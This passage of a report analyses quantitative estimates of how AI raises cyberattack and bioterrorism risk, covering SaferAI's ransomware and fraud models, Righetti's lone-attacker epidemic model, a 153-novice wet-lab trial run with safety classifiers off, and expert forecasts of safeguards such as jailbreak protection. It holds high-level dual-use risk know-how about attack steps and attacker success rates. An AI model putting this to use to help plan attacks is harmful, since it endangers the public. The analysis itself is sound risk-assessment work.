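For the other eight models, SaferAI replaced the human experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It instructed the model to answer as five different specialists, including a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

SaferAI tested this substitute on the ransomware model that the human experts had already worked on. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and these differences compound because the model multiplies the quantities together. If the simulated experts put both the number of attackers and the number of attempts 70% below the human estimates, expected harm would be 91% lower. The human experts estimated much larger increases in total risk from AI than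 the simulated experts did, in some comparisons more than ten times as large.

The simulated experts' estimates also differed less from one another than the humans' did, possibly because all five simulated experts were the same language model with different instructions. Their estimates sometimes implied that an AI model able to solve a harder task would help attackers less than one that could solve only easier tasks. This is inconsistent, because SaferAI had specified that the stronger model could also solve all the easier tasks.

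The human experts also made mistakes. One gave an estimate three times lower than the figure without AI, apparently overlooking that figure, and another gave the same answer for every level of ability. Agreement with the human experts is therefore a limited test. But if the simulated experts underestimated quantities in the other eight models too, SaferAI's results for those models are too low.

### Combining the estimates

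SaferAI used Monte Carlo simulation to combine the estimates. A computer picks a random value from the range for each uncertain quantity, calculates the resulting damage and repeats this many times. In one run it might pick 4 groups, 120 attempts each and an 8% chance of success, which gives about 38 successful attacks. In another it might pick 30 groups, 300 attempts each and a 12% chance, which gives 1,080. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

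In each run, the computer takes all its values from one randomly chosen expert. If that expert is pessimistic about everything, the total can be very high, because their estimates are not mixed with those of other experts.

The average result can be much higher than the most likely one. For quantities such as the number of attackers, SaferAI used a distribution whose average is:

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

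If the number of groups had to be between 1 and 40, and 10 was most likely, the average would be 13.5. Treating 75 and 500 as firm limits on attempts per group gives an average of about 229. Multiplying the two averages gives about 3,100 expected attempts a year, compared with 2,000 from multiplying the most likely values.

The simulation also assumes that quantities vary independently, although SaferAI's calculations link some of them. SaferAI calculates two of its three estimates of the number of attempts by dividing by the chance of success. If that chance were 5% instead of 10%, both estimates would double and the number of successful attacks would stay the same. Drawing the number of attempts and the chance of success separately can therefore exaggerate the uncertainty.

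### How AI changed the risk

SaferAI compared attackers without AI, attackers using the best AI of late 2025, and attackers using a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. With the AI of late 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine models. It rose most for the amateur's email fraud, because the simulated experts thought AI could already write convincing personal messages and gather information on victims. Expected harm was higher still with the hypothetical AI.

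In the other two models, espionage and ransomware against large firms, expected harm fell with the AI of late 2025. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But SaferAI found that the fall was partly an artefact of the ranges the experts gave. If the experts kept the most likely number of groups at 10 but narrowed the range from 1–40 to 5–15, the average would fall from 13.5 to 10. AI would then appear to have reduced the threat by about a quarter, even though the best guess had not changed.

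SaferAI compared the causes of the increases by giving each factor credit in proportion to the logarithm of its change. For example, if AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled their chance of success, harm would rise eightfold, and the number of attackers would receive a third of the credit. None of the four main factors (attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per success) contributed the most in every model. Attempts per attacker never contributed the most, partly because the simulated experts expected more frequent attacks to attract the police.

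AI generally helped most with the steps of gaining access, running malicious code and doing the final damage, but the ranking of steps varied from model to model. SaferAI found no clear sign that AI would lead ransomware groups to attack larger firms. In the electricity models, stronger AI drew more attackers to the major company, but successful attacks increased less there than at the regional company.

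The uncertainty grew in almost every model as AI became more capable. In the human estimates for ransomware, a few very large values pulled the average increase above the 75th percentile of the results. All four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty, so better data on any one of them would still leave the total uncertain. The ranges cover only uncertainty about average annual harm, so even their upper ends don't describe an exceptionally bad year.

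### Benchmark scores and real attacks

No data directly connect scores on Cybench or BountyBench with the success of real attacks, so the models use experts' estimates of the connection. Neither benchmark tests deception or persuasion, but SaferAI used them to estimate AI's effect on email fraud and ransom negotiations, assuming that technical ability gave some indication of those skills.

Reducing a score to the hardest task solved can also misrepresent what an agent can do. In the best BountyBench result that SaferAI used, an AI agent solved the tasks ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st, counting from the easiest. SaferAI added these ranks to get 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, so SaferAI treated the agent as able to solve those 14 and nothing harder. The real agent had solved only two of them, plus three much harder tasks. It may have been less reliable than the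 modelled agent but more useful to an attacker who needed to exploit one difficult flaw.

The benchmarks also limit how well the models can estimate the risk from future AI systems, because once a system can solve every task, further improvement doesn't change its score or the estimated risk. The results for the best AI of late 2025 predate Anthropic's Claude Mythos, so they no longer describe the most capable systems.

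Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they have too little data on harm caused with AI to check their method properly. They suggest comparing predictions with recorded losses. If a model predicted a tenfold increase and losses barely changed, that would be evidence against the model. But losses also change for reasons unrelated to AI. According to SaferAI's sources, the average payment to LockBit affiliates fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to $5,000 in 2025, after police had disrupted the gang. A fall like that could hide a large increase in AI's contribution to losses.

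### Common crime and the worst cases

The nine models are better suited to common crime than to the worst disasters, because SaferAI favoured attacks with a historical record. The models of attacks on electricity systems come closest to a catastrophe. In the more severe one, the attackers want to be able to cause billions of dollars in direct losses, but not so much damage that the victim's government would certainly retaliate. SaferAI measured only economic harm, so the models exclude deaths from power cuts.

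The method also works poorly for attacks that nobody has yet tried. If the number of attackers without AI is zero, multiplying it by any amount of uplift still gives zero. The analyst must instead guess, without past figures, how many people would attempt the attack.

Even for familiar attacks, experts may overlook the rare ones that cause extreme losses. Suppose 99 out of 100 successful attacks cost $1 million each and the other costs $500 million. The average is about $6 million, but an expert who thinks only about typical attacks will say $1 million. SaferAI recognised that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail and suggested modelling extreme losses separately. AIGI, an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, supports numerical estimates where possible, but recommends systematic scenarios for risks where the estimates would have unacceptably large error margins (AIGI, 2025).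 A catastrophic attack on a power grid may well be such a risk.

Adding the nine results would not give the total risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each scenario is narrow, and SaferAI would need many more to cover most attacks. Some may also overlap, since criminals can use passwords stolen in one scenario to carry out ransomware attacks in another.

### When attackers and defenders adapt

SaferAI assumed in its models that defences stay the same while AI improves, arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true at first, but heavy losses would give companies a strong reason to improve their security. Profits would also attract more criminals, who would compete for the easiest targets and make them scarcer.

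These responses can change the result a great deal. If AI raises the chance of success in the ransomware model from 10% to 15%, ten groups making 200 attempts each a year would succeed 300 times instead of 200. If the extra profit attracts five more groups, the number rises to 450. If companies then improve their defences enough to halve the chance of success, it falls to 225. The experts could allow for new attackers when they estimated the number of groups, but nothing in the model makes defences improve as damage rises.

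The models also assume that attackers can use all of an AI system's dangerous abilities, as if its safeguards had failed completely. SaferAI left out safeguards because determined attackers could still get around them, but said that a later version could include the probability that an attacker gains access. The current estimates would be too high for a system whose safeguards work.

Analysts could instead ask experts directly how much damage they expect from a particular AI system. The experts could then consider police action, new defences and changes in criminal behaviour together. But each expert might imagine different attackers and victims, and their totals would not show which assumptions caused a disagreement. Narrow questions help experts discuss the same scenario, but they can also make the experts seem to agree when they would reject how the analyst combines their answers.

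In Halstead and Righetti's worm study, the direct estimates were far higher than those from the step-by-step model, but the two covered different sets of attacks. In a fairer test, the same experts would answer both kinds of question about the same set of attacks, and researchers would then compare their answers with later losses.

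## A lone attacker with AI help in biology

The risk of a biological attack is harder to estimate than that of a cyberattack. Researchers have records of past worms, ransoms and frauds, but no terrorist has yet caused an epidemic. In *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti tried to convert the result of a test on an AI system into a yearly chance of an epidemic and an expected number of deaths.

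Righetti's model covers "lone wolf" attackers, who are individuals or groups of up to five people taking no orders from a state or a terrorist organisation. The attacker makes and releases a known virus, and Righetti counts the outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He left out larger groups, states and weapons that don't spread from person to person, so he suggested treating his estimate as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI of this ability.

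Righetti estimated that if AI passes two particular tests, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he valued at about $100 billion. GovAI's web page for *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* instead gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, 10,000 deaths and $120 billion. It is unclear which version is later, because the web page has no date and the full report gives only the year 2025. The full report is the better guide because it shows the calculation. It gives 0.1% and 0.6% as the median estimates of the people who reviewed Righetti's work.

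### The six inputs

The model multiplies six numbers:

expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × willingness × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

Righetti estimated the first four for each of three groups. His central estimates without further help from AI are below. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

| Input | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | People with STEM bachelor's degrees | Others |
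|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Share of those who could also carry out the attack | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Share who would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |

The numbers of people come from official statistics. For example, about 435,000 Americans a year earn a STEM bachelor's degree. Righetti counted 25 years of graduates, assumed that 60% had enough money, and multiplied by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. This gives about 23 million, which he rounded to 20 million.

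The estimate of the chance of laboratory success relies mostly on expert judgement. The experts Righetti interviewed disagreed strongly: some thought that even a biologist with a PhD would struggle to make a virus outside their own speciality, while others thought that most novices could do it with online resources. In an earlier assessment, 12 specialists put the chance of success at 0–5% for novices and 55–75% for highly skilled people. Righetti also used a survey of biosecurity experts and superforecasters, and checked the answers against error rates in other technical work, such as surgery.

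His percentages allow for people who give up. After studying bomb plots and biological crimes, and looking briefly at how long people stick to diets and gym memberships, he estimated that 32% of attackers who put in a month of work would continue for three months, 16% for six months and 8% for a year. The median survey respondent gave a STEM graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months and 7% after a year, so most successes would come from the few people who keep going for at least six months. To raise the overall success rate much, AI would have to help people who now give up before then.

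Operational success covers the steps a laboratory test leaves out, such as obtaining materials, avoiding the police and releasing the virus. Righetti looked at comparable events, including heists and plots to kill US presidents. In one database of terrorist plots, 10 of the 48 individuals who sought a biological weapon obtained one. He then raised his estimate because people who succeed in the laboratory are probably more capable than average. His text gives 50% for people without PhDs, but his calculation uses 26%. One of his tables also labels these figures as the share of attackers who would be caught or stopped, although the calculation uses them as the share who succeed.

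Willingness is the hardest input to estimate. Most terrorists want attention for a cause and don't try to kill as many people as possible. An infectious disease could also kill their own supporters, and easier weapons are available. But Righetti noted that some extremists want to end civilization or reduce the human population, and that a loner may have fewer people he wants to spare. Righetti judged that about two people with STEM degrees in 30 years might have pursued an epidemic weapon if they had been able to, which gave a rate of 0.01 per million a year. He derived a rate of 0.1 per million from assassination plots against US presidents. He chose 0.03 for STEM graduates, and a higher rate for biologists with PhDs because they are more likely to think of such an attack and to expect it to work.

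Righetti estimated the chance that a release becomes an epidemic by multiplying three subjective probabilities: a 40% chance that any known virus design could cause an epidemic today, a 50% chance that the attacker would pick a suitable one, and an 80% chance that it would then spread. The product is 16%, which he rounded to 20%. He relied partly on private conversations with experts and withheld the details because they are sensitive.

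Righetti based his figure for deaths per epidemic on the history of natural epidemics, including data collected by Marani and colleagues. He assumed an average of 2.5 million deaths, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. The average depends heavily on the rare epidemics that kill the most people. Most of the sources he compared gave averages between 1 million and 4.5 million, but these fell to between 400,000 and 1.1 million when he left out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people.

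### From a test result to a yearly risk

The main result follows from the central estimates. Of the 150,000 biologists with PhDs, 20% could make the virus and 67% of those could carry out the attack, which leaves about 20,000 people. If 0.3 per million of them try each year, the chance of a successful release by this group is about 0.6% a year.

In Righetti's main scenario, AI passes two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 STEM graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza within three months. In the second, AI helps STEM graduates write an attack plan that a panel chosen by the US national security community scores 7 out of 9. Teams using only the internet scored 3.5 in an earlier study. Righetti also assumes that developers add no safeguards.

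He then changed five inputs. He raised laboratory success from 1% to 11% for STEM graduates, as the first test specifies. He assumed it would double to 40% for biologists with PhDs and rise to 1% for everyone else. He also doubled the willingness of the two groups without PhDs, because more people might try if they expected to succeed.

| Yearly chance | Without further help from AI | With AI that passes both tests |
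|---|---|---|
| Successful release by a biologist with a PhD | 0.60% | 1.21% |
| Successful release by a STEM graduate | 0.16% | 3.43% |
| Successful release by anyone else | 0.03% | 1.04% |
| Successful release by any of them | 0.79% | 5.68% |
| Epidemic, if one release in five causes one | 0.16% | 1.14% |

Righetti's own figures of 0.15% and 1.05% differ slightly because he used Monte Carlo simulation. In his estimates, biologists with PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI, but STEM graduates account for most of it with AI.

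The second test has no separate effect on these numbers. Righetti expected AI to improve attackers' planning, but he also expected the people newly able to make a virus to be less exceptional than those who can do so now. He assumed these effects would roughly cancel out, so he left operational success unchanged.

In a more severe scenario, AI also helps discover new viruses that could cause an epidemic as bad as COVID-19. Righetti raised the estimated chance that a release causes an epidemic to 30% and the estimated average death toll to 10 million. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only a little further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise to 52,000 a year.

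### Deaths per epidemic and their value in dollars

Dividing the 12,000 additional deaths by the 0.9-percentage-point rise in the chance of an epidemic gives about 1.3 million deaths per epidemic, about half the 2.5 million that Righetti put into the model. Multiplying his central estimates gives about 24,000 additional deaths a year, rather than 12,000.

The likely reason is that he reported the median of his simulations, but expected harm is an average. If the simulated death tolls follow a log-normal curve, the ranges he reported imply averages about four times as high as the medians, and AI would add roughly 50,000 expected deaths a year. So 12,000 is probably too low an estimate of expected harm, even if every input is right.

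Righetti converted deaths into dollars using the value of a statistical life, a standard tool for deciding how much to spend on safety. Economists estimate it from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $87.50 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $8.75 million to prevent one expected death. Righetti used that value, based on US government guidance and adjusted for inflation, and multiplied it by 12,000 deaths to get $105 billion. The web page's figures work out to $12 million per death.

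Other values are defensible because most victims of a global epidemic would live outside the United States. Righetti listed a global value of $3 million, which would reduce the total to $36 billion for the same number of deaths, and an income-adjusted value of $1.3 million, which would reduce it to about $16 billion.

These dollars also measure something different from the estimate for computer worms. Halstead and Righetti estimated that AI might add $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the harm from worms, counting only economic losses. For epidemics, Righetti estimated economic losses of about $570,000 per death but left them out of his headline figure. For 12,000 deaths, those losses would be about $7 billion, which is within the range for worms, so nearly all of the apparent gap between the two risks comes from the value placed on lives.

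### The inputs that matter most

The laboratory test result accounts for only about a third of the estimated increase in epidemic risk. If STEM graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% and nothing else changes, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.16% to 0.47%. The rest of the increase depends on Righetti's assumptions about the other groups and about willingness to attack. In his own simulations, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when he raised only STEM graduates' laboratory success, to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised only their willingness, to one in a million. Expected deaths exceeded 100,000 a year when he raised both.

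Willingness also has one of the widest ranges. Righetti puts it between 0.03 and 3 per million for biologists with PhDs. At the top of that range, the yearly chance of an epidemic without AI help would be about 1.2%, slightly more than his central estimate with AI help.

One of the comparisons behind the willingness figures seems to contain an error. Righetti counted 32 plots to assassinate a US president since the Second World War. In an appendix, he calculates that this is about one plot for every 400 million people per year, based on an average of 175 million American adults over nearly 80 years. His main text instead gives 32 plots per 400 million, which produces the rate of 0.1 per million. The appendix gives an overall rate of one in a billion for people without PhDs, about 30 times lower than the rate he used for STEM graduates.

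The model multiplies everything else by willingness, so if willingness is 30 times too high for all three groups, AI would add about 400 deaths a year instead of 12,000. But there is also an argument for a higher rate, because police don't publicise every plot. Some experts told Righetti that the true number of attempts with one well-known poison in the United States was more than 30 times the public count. These two errors could roughly cancel out, but nobody has the data to check. Correcting operational success would also raise the result. If people without PhDs succeed 50% of the time, as his text proposes, the chance of an epidemic with AI is about 2% a year.

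Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and supplied their own numbers. In the main scenario, their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6% for the annual chance of an epidemic and from 2,000 to 8,000 for expected deaths. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning, which may have drawn them towards his figures, so their estimates are weaker support for the model than they look. Even so, some of their ranges for the same input did not overlap. Their uncertainty also grew at each stage, from a factor of about 10 for the number of people able to attack to 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for the number of deaths.

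### A trial with 153 novices

When Righetti wrote his report, no large public trial had tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The few earlier hands-on studies, including one by Anthropic, were short or had ten participants or fewer. There was concern because AI had begun to beat specialists in written tests. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

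The non-profit Active Site ran a much larger trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The results appear in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which had Righetti as one of its two senior authors. Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked without human guidance. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

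The five tasks together imitated the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

AI seemed to help more with some parts of the work. In a task that involved keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed the step. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall pattern as a positive trend that was not statistically significant.

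Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it had helped them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Participants who used AI more heavily did no better at the cell-growing task.

### What so few successes can exclude

With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Two more successes among the AI users would have put their group ahead. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

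Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes, about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the outside forecasters they consulted had also expected too many. Using the success rate they observed in the internet group, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial gives stronger evidence about the difference in percentage points. By a standard formula, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about 10 points in favour of the internet group to about 7 points in favour of the AI group. A 10-point increase from AI, as in Righetti's first test, falls outside this interval, so the models of mid-2025 probably did not help novices that much in this setting, though they may have doubled a small chance of success.

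The trial was easier than the test Righetti had defined, in which participants had three months and had to buy their own supplies. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and assessed the tasks separately, so the participants' success rates do not measure how many novices could complete a whole project alone. Participants also received hourly pay and attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, whereas Righetti expected most real attackers to give up within three months.

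Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a single statistical model. It estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.3 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). Pooling uses much more information than nine successes, but it assumes that the effects on different tasks are related. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

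These estimates make little difference in Righetti's model. If AI multiplies laboratory success by 1.3 for people without PhDs and changes nothing else, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.16% to 0.17%, or to 0.21% at the top of the interval. The effect is small because biologists with PhDs account for most of the risk without AI, and the trial did not test people like them. A fivefold improvement for people without PhDs would roughly double the chance of an epidemic. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters also associated a fivefold improvement in a future trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

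Hong and colleagues warned against using their results as a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill at using them are improving. No published laboratory trial of this size appears to have tested 2026 models.

### The dispute over hands-on skill

Sceptics think the trial exposed a lasting limit on what AI can teach. Abi Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, argues that AI helps with research and planning but much less with physical work. In her example, an attack that requires seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, works less than 1% of the time. In *Tacit Knowledge*, she compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and failing repeatedly under supervision. Students may need more than 50 attempts to master even a skill as basic as moving small amounts of liquid. In Hindustan Times'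 *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the microbiologist Michael Imperiale said that putting a viral molecule into cells and hoping for a virus is not enough. The article added that textbooks alone cannot teach someone how to fix a failed experiment.

Some historical evidence supports the sceptics. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. It failed several times to make biological weapons, possibly because of contamination, and used nerve gas instead. Righetti also cites a study that found only nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019. Neither example involved AI, but Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and people than a lone attacker would.

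Righetti replies that much of the evidence about hands-on skill comes from the 1980s and 1990s. Laboratory methods have since become simpler, and people can watch videos of many of them. Some of the experts he interviewed also stressed how much talent varies. A typical novice might need years of practice, but when millions of people have the relevant education, the fastest learners among them matter more than the typical novice.

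The trial supports part of this reply. More than half of the participants without AI managed to grow cells, which many people assumed took skills that novices could learn only from a mentor. Five of them also completed all the core tasks. These successes suggest that lack of practice is a smaller obstacle for some tasks than experts had thought. They don't show that a novice could make a weapon, because, as Olvera points out, the trial used a virus simpler than influenza and did not cover an actual attack.

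Participants lacked hands-on skill, but wrong advice from AI also held them back. Joe Torres, the trial's other senior author, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research organisation RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with AI and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to the summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. This weakens the sceptics' case because developers can correct a model's errors more easily than they can give its users practice.

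Novices also struggle to get the best out of a model. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on written and computer-based biology tasks and found that AI helped them substantially. On one set of virology questions, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 22% for experts without it. But recent models answering alone scored between 55% and 61%, about twice the score of the novices with AI. People who knew more biology might have noticed more of the models' errors and asked better questions.

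Olvera's calculation also depends on how many steps AI helps with. Raising the chance of success at one of the seven steps from 50% to 100% would double the overall chance, but raising all seven from 50% to 60% would more than triple it. In the trial, the AI group made small gains at nearly all the steps but did not complete more projects within eight weeks. A longer trial could show whether the AI users were close to finishing or had stopped at steps where the models could not help them.

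## Expert forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Righetti built his estimate from six inputs, most of them uncertain, but forecasters can also judge the chance of an epidemic directly. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert's answer was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI had reached certain abilities.

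Like Clauset and Woodard's estimates for terrorism, these figures give the chance that deaths exceed a fixed number, so an epidemic that kills 110,000 people counts the same as one that kills 100 million. If every such epidemic killed 100,000 people, an annual chance of 0.3% would mean 300 expected deaths a year, and 1.5% would mean 1,500. If they killed 2.5 million people on average, as Righetti assumes, the expected deaths would be 7,500 and 37,500 a year.

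### The panel and its answers

The experts included heads of molecular biology laboratories, think-tank researchers and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. More than three-quarters had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

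The panel considered thirteen possible test results for AI. In one, AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test about solving problems in virology experiments. The median expert thought this would raise the yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5%, and forecasts for several other results showed similar increases. The median forecast was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make living influenza virus.

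A written test raised the median more than a demonstration that half of non-experts could make a virus, which is odd. The experts may have thought that good advice is most dangerous when given to people who already have laboratory skills, as in Righetti's model, where biologists with PhDs account for most of the risk without AI. But the medians may also be too imprecise for the difference between 1.25% and 1.5% to be meaningful.

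The superforecasters' answers were similar to the experts', which is some reassurance that the biologists were not simply exaggerating the importance of their own field. In the survey about computer worms, by contrast, the median expert put the risk without AI progress at more than twice the superforecasters' figure.

The results also resemble the estimates of the people who reviewed Righetti's model, whose median rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Righetti was an author of both studies and thanks the institute in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* for helping to run his survey. The two panels also judged different events, since his reviewers considered only lone attackers and a threshold of 10,000 deaths.

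### What the 1.5% depends on

A conditional forecast is an estimate of how likely something is if something else happens first. The experts who gave 1.5% were assuming that AI had passed the virology test by early 2026. They were not predicting that it would, and most thought that the abilities in the survey would arrive between 2030 and 2040.

The two forecasts still have to fit together. For any one person:

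overall risk = (chance AI passes × risk if it passes) + (chance it fails × risk if it fails)

If the overall risk is 0.3% and the risk after a pass is 1.5%, the chance of a pass can't be more than 20%, because a higher chance would push the overall risk above 0.3% even if there were no risk after a failure. If the chance of a pass is 10%, the risk after a failure is about 0.17%. The medians come from different people and don't have to fit this arithmetic exactly, but they are consistent with a panel that thought an early pass unlikely.

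The forecast also doesn't mean that passing the test would cause the extra risk. If AI passed years early, forecasters would conclude that it was improving quickly in general and expect it to help attackers with many things the test doesn't measure. A developer therefore couldn't lower the risk by 1.2 percentage points just by training its model to do badly on the test.

AI had already met one of the conditions. The institute, working with SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the top team of virologists as of April 2025, about five years earlier than most participants had expected. AI had probably also met another condition, strong performance on long written questions about making biological weapons.

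Since o3 passed the test, the experts' answers, taken literally, imply a risk of 1.5% for 2028. But experts who expected no AI to pass until after 2030 may have imagined a far more capable system passing. o3's pass was evidence about the test as well as about AI, so they might reasonably have lowered their estimate of the risk that a pass implies.

A later survey supports this reading. In August 2025, Active Site contacted the institute about its laboratory trial, and the institute then surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. By then o3 had matched virologists on the test, yet the median forecast was still a 0.3% chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The definition of such an outbreak was slightly broader than before, because it included any that caused $1 trillion in damage, and this should have raised the estimate a little. The later panel may not have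 known about the test result, or may have thought it mattered less than the earlier experts had expected.

### The estimated effect of safeguards

The 2025 panel also estimated how much two sets of measures would reduce the risk if AI could teach non-experts to make influenza. In the first, AI companies would keep their most advanced models closed, so that nobody outside the company could copy them, and protect them against jailbreaks, the tricks that make a model ignore its restrictions. In the second, major economies would legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders.

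With both measures in place, the experts' median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4%. The measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added to the 0.3% baseline. This compares group medians, so the median change in individual experts' estimates could be different.

The measures work at different points in an attack. Checks on orders apply no matter which model the attacker used, and even if he used none. Protection against jailbreaks helps only if attackers cannot get an equally capable model elsewhere. The forecast assumed that they could not, and that governments and companies would adopt the measures, so the 0.4% figure does not estimate the risk without that adoption.

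### Means, medians and the people who are most worried

The chart with the 2025 forecasts shows a 95% confidence interval around each median. The interval indicates how far the median might move with another sample of experts, and it can be narrow even when individual experts disagree enormously. The later survey shows this disagreement better. According to Forecasting Research Institute figures, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, so the middle half of the panel covers a 200-fold range.

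With answers so far apart, it matters a great deal how the analyst combines them. Suppose five forecasters give these probabilities for the coming year:

| Forecaster | A | B | C | D | E | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.3% | 1% | 10% | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| E is less worried | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.3% | 1% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| E is more worried | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.3% | 1% | 30% | 0.3% | 6.3% |

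The median never changes, because it depends only on the middle answer. The mean depends mostly on E's answer, which makes up 88% of the total in the first row. If three of the five had answered zero and the other two 5%, the median would be zero and the mean 2%.

Whether a safeguard is worth its cost can depend on whether we use the median or the mean of the same five people's forecasts. Suppose that an epidemic would cost $1 trillion, and that a safeguard costing $5 billion a year would halve its probability. If we use the median of 0.3%, the safeguard prevents $1.5 billion of expected harm a year and isn't worth the money, but if we use the mean of 2.3%, it prevents more than $11 billion and clearly is.

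Neither the mean nor the median is always right. If a government has no reason to trust one forecaster over another, it can treat each as having a one in five chance of being correct, and it should then act on the mean. But E may have misread the question or typed 10% instead of 0.1%. One expert in the SaferAI ransomware study apparently made a similar mistake by overlooking the starting figure. The median guards against such mistakes, but it also ignores E when E knows something the others don't. For rare disasters this can be a serious problem, because expected harm may depend mainly on whether the most worried people are right.

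The published quartiles set a minimum for the mean of the real panel. If a quarter of the answers were at least 1% and another quarter at least 0.3%, the mean was at least about 0.33%, slightly above the median. The quartiles don't set a similar upper limit. If the most worried quarter gave 5% on average, the overall mean would be at least 1.3%.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

Nobody can yet check the forecasts for 2028. Even ten years without a human-caused epidemic would do little to show whether the risk is 0.3% or 1.5% a year, because the chance of ten such years is 97% at the lower risk and 86% at the higher one.

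Forecasters have done badly on the related questions that already have answers, though in opposite directions. The 2025 panel expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test. The 2025–26 panel expected AI to help novices complete the three core tasks in Active Site's trial much more than it did.

| Median forecast of success | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
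| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The virologists were the least accurate on both questions, mainly because they expected novices to do well even without AI. But only 17 virologists took part, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. When the institute resampled the answers, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the resamples. A single trial also provides little evidence about who forecasts best in general.

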